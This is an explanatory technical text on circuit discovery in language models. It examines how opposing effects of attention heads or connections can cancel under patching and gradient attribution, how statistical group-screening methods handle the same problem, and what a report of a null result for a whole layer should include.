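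### Connections whose sign is unstable

Ranking by sign only makes sense if the sign is reliable. In their shared-task entry, Nikankin and colleagues scored connections with EAP-IG on ten resamples of the data. The sign differed between resamples for 9.1% of connections in GPT-2 small on IOI and 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. Both figures exclude connections with an average score very close to zero.

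A connection's score can have an unstable sign because the connection does almost nothing and the score is noise, or because the connection helps on some prompts and hurts on others, so that its average depends on which prompts are in the sample. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, give a reason to take the second explanation seriously. On a subject–verb agreement task in GPT-2 small, they found two groups of sentence templates whose circuits had almost no connections in common. They describe the usual procedure as averaging a connection's scores over prompts and then taking the absolute value. Opposite effects on different prompts therefore cancel before the absolute value is taken, even when the ranking ignores signs.

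Nikankin and colleagues treated instability as possible noise and removed connections whose confidence interval contained a threshold. They calculated the interval by dividing the standard deviation across the ten resamples by √10. But for this kind of resampling, the standard deviation already estimates the score's uncertainty, so the intervals are about three times too narrow and the filter keeps more unstable connections than a 95% level implies.

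On the validation data, this filter alone improved CPR for all six combinations of model and task. But it worsened CMD for four of them, raising it from 0.025 to 0.285 for Qwen on IOI. Some of the removed connections therefore seem to matter for reproducing the model's behaviour, even if they don't help it reach the right answer.

Nikankin and colleagues found that absolute ranking could select too many negative connections for CMD, so they used a different remedy. They fill a chosen share of the circuit with the connections that have the highest positive scores, then select the rest by absolute score. If the circuit has four of the invented connections and the positive share is 75%, this method picks those scored +2.0, +1.5 and +1.0, then the one scored −1.8. The circuit reaches 108% of the full score, compared with 28% under absolute ranking.

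The measured gains were smaller and less consistent. In validation, the remedy alone almost halved the CMD for GPT-2 small on IOI, from 0.041 to 0.022, but it improved CMD in only three of the six model-task combinations. The submitted version also replaced the usual step-by-step selection of connections with a search for the best overall set. On the public test data, it improved CMD by 1% to 5% in four combinations and worsened it by 3% and 16% in the other two.

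They also chose the share of positive connections separately for each model and task, using validation scores. Adjusting this share lowers CMD by balancing the effects of omitted helpful and harmful connections, which brings the circuit's score closer to the model's. A lower CMD obtained this way is weak evidence that the circuit contains the right connections.

### When the two routes from one component nearly cancel

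Gradient-based scores can also miss a single component whose direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in attribution patching, which scores components the way EAP scores connections. The gradient adds up the effects along every route from the component to the output. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the effect through a later layer is −0.90, for a true total of 0.10. If the straight-line estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large in magnitude, it comes out as −0.99, and the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

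The correction, GradDrop, calculates the estimate once for each layer of the model. Each time, it sets the gradient through that layer to zero, which removes every route that passes through it. It then combines the absolute values:

score = (1 / (L − 1)) × (sum over all L layers of |estimate with that layer dropped|)

The division is by L − 1 because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero. In a 12-layer model where the indirect effect runs through a single later layer, the example works out as follows:

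- dropping the component's own layer gives 0
- dropping the layer that carries the indirect effect gives 1.00
- dropping any of the other ten layers gives 0.01

The score is (1.00 + 10 × 0.01) / 11 = 0.10, which equals the true total only by coincidence. GradDrop is designed to rank the component high enough that a researcher will check it with ordinary patching, not to estimate the total accurately.

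Kramár and colleagues tested the method on individual neurons of Pythia-12B, using a prompt to name the country a city is in. GradDrop greatly improved the ranking of the most important neurons that the ordinary estimate had missed. For three neurons they highlight, the ratios of the size of the direct effect to that of the total effect were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median ratio among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. Later components must have offset at least 81% of the first neuron's direct effect and at least 92% of the second's. The third has no direct effect, so any cancellation there must be between different indirect routes.

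The full method, AtP\*, combines GradDrop with a second correction, which recalculates attention weights exactly instead of estimating them from a gradient. This second correction produced most of the improvement for attention components on the same prompt. GradDrop requires an extra backward pass for every layer, although reusing intermediate results roughly halves the extra computation.

GradDrop was less useful when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts. Near-cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair of prompts, so a component that the estimate misses on one pair usually shows up on others, and it stays visible in the average because they take the absolute value for each pair first. They recommend AtP\* for single pairs of prompts, but for larger sets they recommend only the attention correction for attention components and the uncorrected estimate for neurons. Later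 circuit studies, including those by Nikankin and colleagues and by Bayat Makou and colleagues, have often used EAP-IG instead, but it also sums the routes' signed effects.

Kramár and colleagues judge both methods' rankings by each component's total effect under ordinary noising, so neither method changes what counts as important. If the direct and indirect effects are exactly 1.00 and −1.00, GradDrop gives the component a score of 0.09, which may be enough for a researcher to check it. Ordinary patching will then give a total effect of zero, and the researcher will discard the component as a false alarm. The researcher can still see the two opposing routes in the separate estimates with each layer dropped, but only by keeping those estimates instead of the combined score.

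## How can a null result for a coarse unit be tested?

A researcher who patches whole layers and drops those with no effect assumes that the effects of the heads inside a dropped layer don't cancel out. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) states the usual form of this assumption as its key hypothesis: corrupting an important component changes performance a lot, and corrupting an unimportant one changes it very little. This is close to a definition of importance for a single head, but it holds for a layer only if the strong effects inside mostly have the same sign. Statisticians stated this same-sign condition in 1961 for experiments with too many inputs to test one at a time.

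### Group screening and the signs of effects

In 1943, Dorfman described how to screen people for a disease by testing pooled blood samples. A negative result clears everyone in the pool, because one person's healthy blood can't cancel another person's infection. Morris (2006), in *An Overview of Group Factor Screening*, describes how Watson applied the idea to experiments in 1961. The experimenter sorts the inputs, called factors, into groups and switches all the factors in a group together. In a second stage, the experimenter tests factors one at a time, but only those from groups that changed the outcome.

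Two of Watson's seven assumptions rule out cancellation. Watson assumed that every factor that matters has the same positive effect, and that the experimenter knows the direction of every possible effect in advance. Without these assumptions, effects can cancel, as in Morris's example of 50 factors in seven groups. One group contains effects of +3 and −2, so its net effect is +1, and the measurement has a standard error of 1.4. A two-sided test at the 5% level would detect this group about 11% of the time, compared with 56% for a group that contains only the +3 effect.

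Sequential bifurcation, which Bettonvil and Kleijnen developed for computer simulations, relies on the same condition. It tests all the factors together, splits the group in half if there is an effect, and continues with each half that still shows one. Bettonvil (1989), in *Sequential bifurcation*, assumes that the signs are known from the subject matter. In a simulation of a queue, for example, adding servers shortens the expected wait. The experimenter can then swap the "high" and "low" settings of any factor with a negative effect, which makes every effect zero or positive. After that, a group's total is at least as large as any effect inside it:

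β₁ ≤ β₁ + β₂ + … + βₙ

If all the effects in a group have the same sign, none can be larger in magnitude than their total, so a single test showing that the total is below the threshold for importance also shows that every member is below it. This doesn't hold when the signs are mixed. Effects of +3 and −2 add up to +1, so a group with a small total can still contain a member with a large effect.

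When the condition holds, the method needs far fewer observations than there are factors. In one of Bettonvil's examples, 16 observations are enough to find the three factors that matter among 128. With 1,024 factors, of which eight matter, the method needs at most 65 observations. In Pujol's implementation for the statistics language R, the user still has to supply a plus or minus sign for every factor.

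Nobody can supply such a list for the heads of a language model. Researchers run patching experiments partly to find the sign of a head's effect, and that sign can change from one task to another.

Sanchez, Wan and Lucas (2005), in *A Two-Phase Screening Procedure for Simulation Experiments*, tested what happens when the assumption fails. They simulated experiments with 7 to 511 factors, about a fifth of which had effects large enough to count as critical, and ran a version of sequential bifurcation designed to find at least 95% of the critical factors. When about a quarter of the effects were negative, it found 88% of the critical factors in most of the experiments. When half were negative and the effects added up to zero, it identified no important factors in 5,800 trials.

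The failed searches also used the fewest runs, stopping after about 11 on average even with 511 factors, whereas a successful search of that size took more than 17,000. Morris reports a similar result from a numerical study by Mauro and Smith, in which the second stage needed the fewest runs when positive and negative effects were equally common. A coarse search may therefore finish quickly either because the system is simple or because the first step missed most of the important factors.

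Sanchez and colleagues fixed this by estimating the signs first. A short preliminary experiment, with about one run per factor, separates the factors that seem to have negative effects from the rest. Sequential bifurcation then screens each set separately. This method found at least 99.7% of the critical factors in every condition. With 511 factors, the preliminary experiment accounted for only about 3% of the runs. It sometimes put factors in the wrong set, but these were mostly unimportant ones.

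Their solution doesn't carry over directly to neural networks. One simulation run per factor gives only a rough estimate because the results vary between runs. But a language model gives the same logits every time it processes the same prompts, so patching each head once would already measure every head's effect on those prompts, and screening would be unnecessary. For a network, the preliminary estimate of the signs has to come from something that takes less compute than patching, such as a gradient.

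*Validating the assumptions of sequential bifurcation* lists "heredity" as another condition besides known signs: a factor with no important effect of its own has no important interactions either. Two heads that feed an OR gate violate this condition.

### What starting with layers saves

If each patch takes one run on a batch of prompts, the costs for the attention heads of GPT-2 small are as follows.

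| Search | Runs |
|---|---|
| Every attention layer | 12 |
| Every attention layer, then the heads of the best three | 48 |
| Every head | 144 |
| Every head at each of 15 token positions | 2,160 |

Testing layers first, then only the heads in the three most helpful layers, saves 96 of 144 runs, but on IOI it can easily drop layer 10. In the TransformerLens demo, restoring that layer's clean output did not help the right answer, so layer 10 would not be among the three. The search would then miss six of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit: name mover 10.0, negative head 10.7 and four backup heads.

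Those 26 heads are spread over 11 of the 12 layers. A search that kept every layer with a circuit head would take 12 runs for the layers and 132 for their heads, or 144 in total, which is as many as testing every head individually. The 48-run search needs fewer runs only because it drops layers that contain part of the circuit.

Group screening has the same limit even when all the signs are known. Morris gives a formula by Patel for a two-stage search without measurement error. If each of f factors matters with probability p, the search needs the fewest runs, about 2f√p + 1, when each group contains about 1/√p factors. With 26 important heads out of 144, the best group size is two or three heads and the search takes about 123 runs, not many fewer than the 144 needed to test every head. If only three heads mattered, the best group size would be seven and the search would take about 43 runs.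 Groups as large as a 12-head layer make sense only when important heads are very rare.

Starting with layers saves more runs in larger models. In a model with 36 layers of 32 heads, patching every head takes 1,152 runs, while patching every layer and then the heads in the best three takes 132. Each run also takes more compute in a larger model, so researchers have more reason both to start with layers and to check the layers they drop.

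### Recent methods that search from coarse to fine

Haider and colleagues search at several levels at once by learning a mask between 0 and 1 for every attention layer, MLP, head and neuron. A mask of 1 keeps the clean activation, and 0 replaces it with the corrupted one. Training rewards predictions close to the full model's, a sufficiently large logit difference and as many zero masks as possible.

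The method trains the masks at all levels together, so it doesn't drop a layer based on a single patch. But once training sets a layer's mask to zero, the masks of all its heads become zero too. The objective even favours dropping heads that offset each other exactly, since removing both leaves the predictions unchanged and sets two more masks to zero.

This method removed half of GPT-2 small's attention layers on IOI, including layers 1, 6, 8 and 11. Layer 8 contains two of the heads that steer the name movers, and layer 11 contains negative head 11.10. The remaining circuit ranked the right name higher on 95.8% of prompts, with a logit difference of 5.0. Wang and colleagues measured 3.56 for the intact model on similar sentences, so the method probably removed some components that reduce the logit difference. Haider and colleagues interpret the removed attention layers as a sign that IOI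 depends mainly on MLPs. Their result shows that the model can do the task with corrupted activations in those layers, but the heads inside them could still have strong effects.

Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, first score each head separately by multiplying the size of its weights by the size of the difference between its clean and corrupted activations. The scores are unsigned, so opposite signs can't cancel at this step. The method then combines the high-scoring heads with those an ordinary pruning method would keep, which leaves fewer than half of the heads on average, and applies path patching to the remaining heads. The path patching step uses a threshold on absolute effects, so it can select harmful heads as well as helpful ones. The whole procedure takes 60% to 93% less time than path patching every head.

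The filter still drops important heads for other reasons. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it kept 54 heads, including 19 of the 21 that path patching selects in the full model. In GPT-2 large, it kept 220 of 720 heads but only 53% of the 193 that path patching selects. A head's activations can change a lot without affecting the answer, and a small change can matter if later components are sensitive to it.

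Some studies begin with a coarse stage for reasons other than saving compute. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), a study of how Gemma-2 2B learns from examples in a prompt, first finds which token positions exchange information, then removes heads, then removes connections between heads. The researchers could have started with the connections, but they wanted a circuit in which all the connections between two positions could be interpreted together. Heads with opposing effects could still make a link between two positions look unnecessary at the first stage, which would exclude it from the later stages.

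Methods that remove components one at a time have a related problem. Iterative patching starts from the full model and works through the layers, removing each component if doing so does not significantly reduce performance. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that fit formulas to data, finds that early removals can lock this search into unnecessarily large circuits.

When heads have opposing effects, the order in which the search tests them can also change which ones it keeps. Take the invented layer with contributions of +1.2, +0.3 and −1.4 and a clean score of 3.5, and suppose the search compares every new score with the original one. If it tests the −1.4 head first, removing that head raises the score to 4.9. Removing the +1.2 head next lowers the score only to 3.7, which is still above 3.5, so the search removes both heads. If it tests the +1.2 head first, the score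 falls to 2.3 and the search keeps that head.

### Checks on a layer with no effect

Suppose a researcher has noised a 12-head layer, found almost no change, and saved the activations of the clean and corrupted runs. The table lists further checks, roughly from least to most computation, and the result each would give for this example layer if its effects are direct and additive.

| Check | Further runs | Result for the invented layer |
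|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of each head, with everything later frozen | None | +1.5 from the helpful heads, −1.4 from the harmful one |
| Gradient estimate for each head | One backward pass for the whole model | Signed sum 0.1, absolute sum 2.9 |
| Patching the layer in the other direction | 1 | 0.1 again |
| Patching helpful and harmful heads separately | 2 | +1.5 and −1.4 |
| Four random half-splits | 8 | At least 1.1 in each half if the split separates the two strongest heads |
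| Patching every head | 12 | +1.2, +0.3 and −1.4 |

**Direct effects.** With every later component and the final normalisation frozen, a head's direct effect is simple arithmetic on the saved activations:

direct effect = (clean output − corrupted output) · (u_right − u_wrong) / S

Path patching takes one run per head because it recomputes the MLPs. Either method would reveal the effects of heads 10.0 and 10.7, but neither can rule out effects in an early or middle layer, because the heads there may act only through later heads.

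**A gradient estimate** covers indirect effects as well. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library for finding circuits, describes attribution patching as scoring every connection in a single forward and backward pass. The same kind of calculation scores heads. The researcher can add up the scores of a layer's heads twice, once with their signs and once as absolute values. A small signed sum with a large absolute sum suggests cancellation. If the signed sum differs much from the measured effect of patching the layer, the gradient's linear approximation is poor and the absolute sum isn't reliable either.

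*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that using the gradient is fast but less accurate. It can miss saturated heads and heads whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. To also detect effects that oppose each other across prompts or positions, the researcher has to take the absolute value for each prompt or position before summing the effects.

Absolute sums have a bias of their own, because errors can't cancel in them. If 12 heads have no effect at all but each estimate has a random error of about 0.05, the absolute sum will be around 0.5. For 3,072 neurons with errors of 0.001, it will be around 2.5. A researcher can remove this bias by taking each member's sign from one half of the prompts and its score from the other half:

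corrected sum = Σ (sign of eᵢ in the first half) × (eᵢ in the second half)

Members without real effects then contribute zero on average.

Reporting a unit's strongest single member also helps. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) patched every head and MLP in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B to find what determines which tool the model calls. The summed effects grew with depth, but the strongest single head was not at the depth where the sums were largest. Attention accounted for 80% to 88% of the total effect, largely because heads outnumber MLPs. The average MLP had 1.94 times the effect of the average head in Gemma and 4.19 times in Qwen.

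If noising a unit has no effect because components outside it can do the same job, denoising it may still have a large effect. For instance, the effects of the four circuit heads in layer 9 nearly cancel under noising, but all four heads help under denoising. If the heads' effects simply add and cancel, however, noising and denoising give the same null result.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) builds this check into its search. It patches the same set of heads in both directions and scores the set by how much of the effect its removal takes away and its insertion restores. Because it patches the heads together, the score includes their interactions. According to the paper, its comparison with ranking single heads doesn't show how much the scoring or the search helps on its own, because both differ between the two methods.

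A researcher can **noise the helpful and harmful heads separately**, after sorting them by the sign of their gradient scores or direct effects. This is the closest equivalent of what Sanchez and colleagues do with simulations. Unlike the gradient sum, it measures each group's actual effect, including interactions within the group. The sorting and patching should use different sets of prompts, because otherwise the sorting alone will tend to make one group look helpful and the other harmful.

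This check fails if the estimated signs are wrong. It also fails for heads that help on some prompts and hurt on others. Later components can still respond to the patches, so a group of name movers may look unimportant in this check too.

### Splitting a unit at random

A random split needs no estimate of the signs. The researcher divides the 12 heads into two groups of six and patches each group. Suppose that only two heads matter and that they offset each other. Once one of them has a place, 11 places remain for the other, six of them in the opposite group. A split therefore separates the pair with probability 6/11, or 55%. The probability that four independent splits all fail to separate it is

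(5/11)⁴ ≈ 4%

Four splits take eight runs. Patching each head separately takes twelve and also identifies the heads responsible, so random splitting is hardly worth it for a layer of this size. If effects add, four runs are enough, because the researcher can patch one group per split and get the other group's effect by subtraction. But patching both groups also tests whether the effects add. Suppose, as in an earlier invented example, that two heads each directly lower the score by 1 and that a later neuron adds 2 only if it receives a signal from both. Noising both heads removes both direct effects and the neuron's 2, so the score stays the same. Noising either one removes one direct effect and the neuron's 2, so the score falls by 1. A split that separates these heads therefore shows an effect of +1 in each group, even though noising both heads together shows no effect.

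The researcher can also choose the splits instead of drawing them at random. Each head gets a different four-digit binary number, and each digit defines one split. Heads with a zero in that digit go in one group, and heads with a one go in the other. Any two heads differ in at least one digit, so the four splits separate every pair. The researcher can choose the numbers so that every split has six heads per group. This takes the same eight runs and removes the 4% risk.

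Splitting saves more runs in larger units. Suppose two neurons among the 3,072 in an MLP layer cancel each other. Each random split into halves has a 50% chance of separating them, so the chance that seven splits all fail to separate them is less than 1%. Testing both halves of seven splits takes 14 runs, compared with 3,072 for testing every neuron individually. Once a split separates the two neurons, their effects no longer cancel within either half, and repeated halving finds each neuron in about 11 more steps.

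Splits are much less sensitive when the opposition is spread over many members. If the effects add and their total is near zero, the typical effect of a random half is about

½ √(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²)

For effects of +1 and −1, this gives 0.7. If all 3,072 neurons have effects of size 0.001, half of them positive, the absolute values add up to 3.1, but the typical effect of a random half is only 0.03, which few experiments could distinguish from zero. Gradient estimates work better in that case, because a researcher can use them to sort the neurons by sign before patching.

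Half-splits also can't reveal when components outside the unit compensate for its loss. If later heads compensate for the loss of all three name movers, they can probably compensate for the loss of one or two.

### When the coarse result is enough

A null result for a layer correctly predicts the effect of replacing the whole layer in the same way, on similar prompts, measured with the same metric. Cancellation inside the layer doesn't weaken that prediction, because the replacement removes the opposing heads together.

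Some uses of a null result require no further test. An engineer who wants to make a model smaller or faster for one task needs to know only whether a layer can be removed, not whether its heads were idle or cancelled each other out. Haider and colleagues' GPT-2 small circuit for completing a date range with a later year keeps 9 of the 144 heads and gets 99.2% of the test prompts right. This is good evidence that the model can do the task with corrupted values in the other 135 heads, whatever those heads normally do.

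Coarse patches are also suited to testing a proposed circuit by replacing everything outside it, which Heimersheim and Nanda call confirmatory patching. They recommend prompts with narrow differences for exploration, but a wide range of prompts for this test, so that it varies everything the circuit is supposed to handle. A null result then confirms that the circuit is sufficient on those prompts.

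The prediction stops holding when someone removes only part of the layer. If an engineer drops layer 10 because patching it had no effect, and a colleague later restores half of its heads to recover some other ability, the score on the first task could rise or fall a lot. Null results for two units removed separately also don't show that removing both would have no effect. GPT-2 small can still do IOI when any one MLP after the first is removed, but not when all of them are.

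A layer's average effect can also be near zero when its effects on individual prompts are large. If the layer raises the logit difference by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, replacing the layer changes the logit difference on every prompt. Someone who needs a prediction for each prompt should look at the spread of the effects as well as their mean.

### What a report of a null result should state

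Bayat Makou and colleagues provide a good example, although their null result concerns a different question. They looked for signs that Pythia models use different computations for rare and common words, and found no reliable evidence. They report that the smallest accuracy advantage their test could detect with 80% probability was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They also state that they did not test token positions or features inside components.

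As a positive control, they also trained small transformers on a task with two rules, confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for each rule, and checked that their method detected the difference. A simple equivalent for a null layer is to run the same code on a unit with a known effect, such as the residual stream at the final token.

Their results also show why a report must specify exactly what the experimenters replaced. Many circuit studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, not just the selected ones. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A reader could easily conclude that the connections outside the circuit are unnecessary, even though the experiment left many of them in place.

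A report of a null result for a coarse unit should therefore include:

- the components and token positions in the unit
- the source of the replacement activations, and whether the patch was noising or denoising
- the metric, with its values on the clean and corrupted runs
- the number of prompts, the confidence interval and the spread across prompts
- whether later components could respond to the patch
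- the absolute sum of the members' effects and the strongest single effect, or a statement that nobody measured them

For the invented layer, a report could cover most of this in three sentences (the prompts and margins are also invented): "We noised all 12 heads at every position with activations from three-name prompts and let later components respond. This lowered the mean logit difference from 3.5 to 3.4 on 500 prompt pairs (95% interval for the fall: 0.05 to 0.15). When we noised each head separately, the absolute values of the effects summed to 2.9, and the strongest effect was −1.4."
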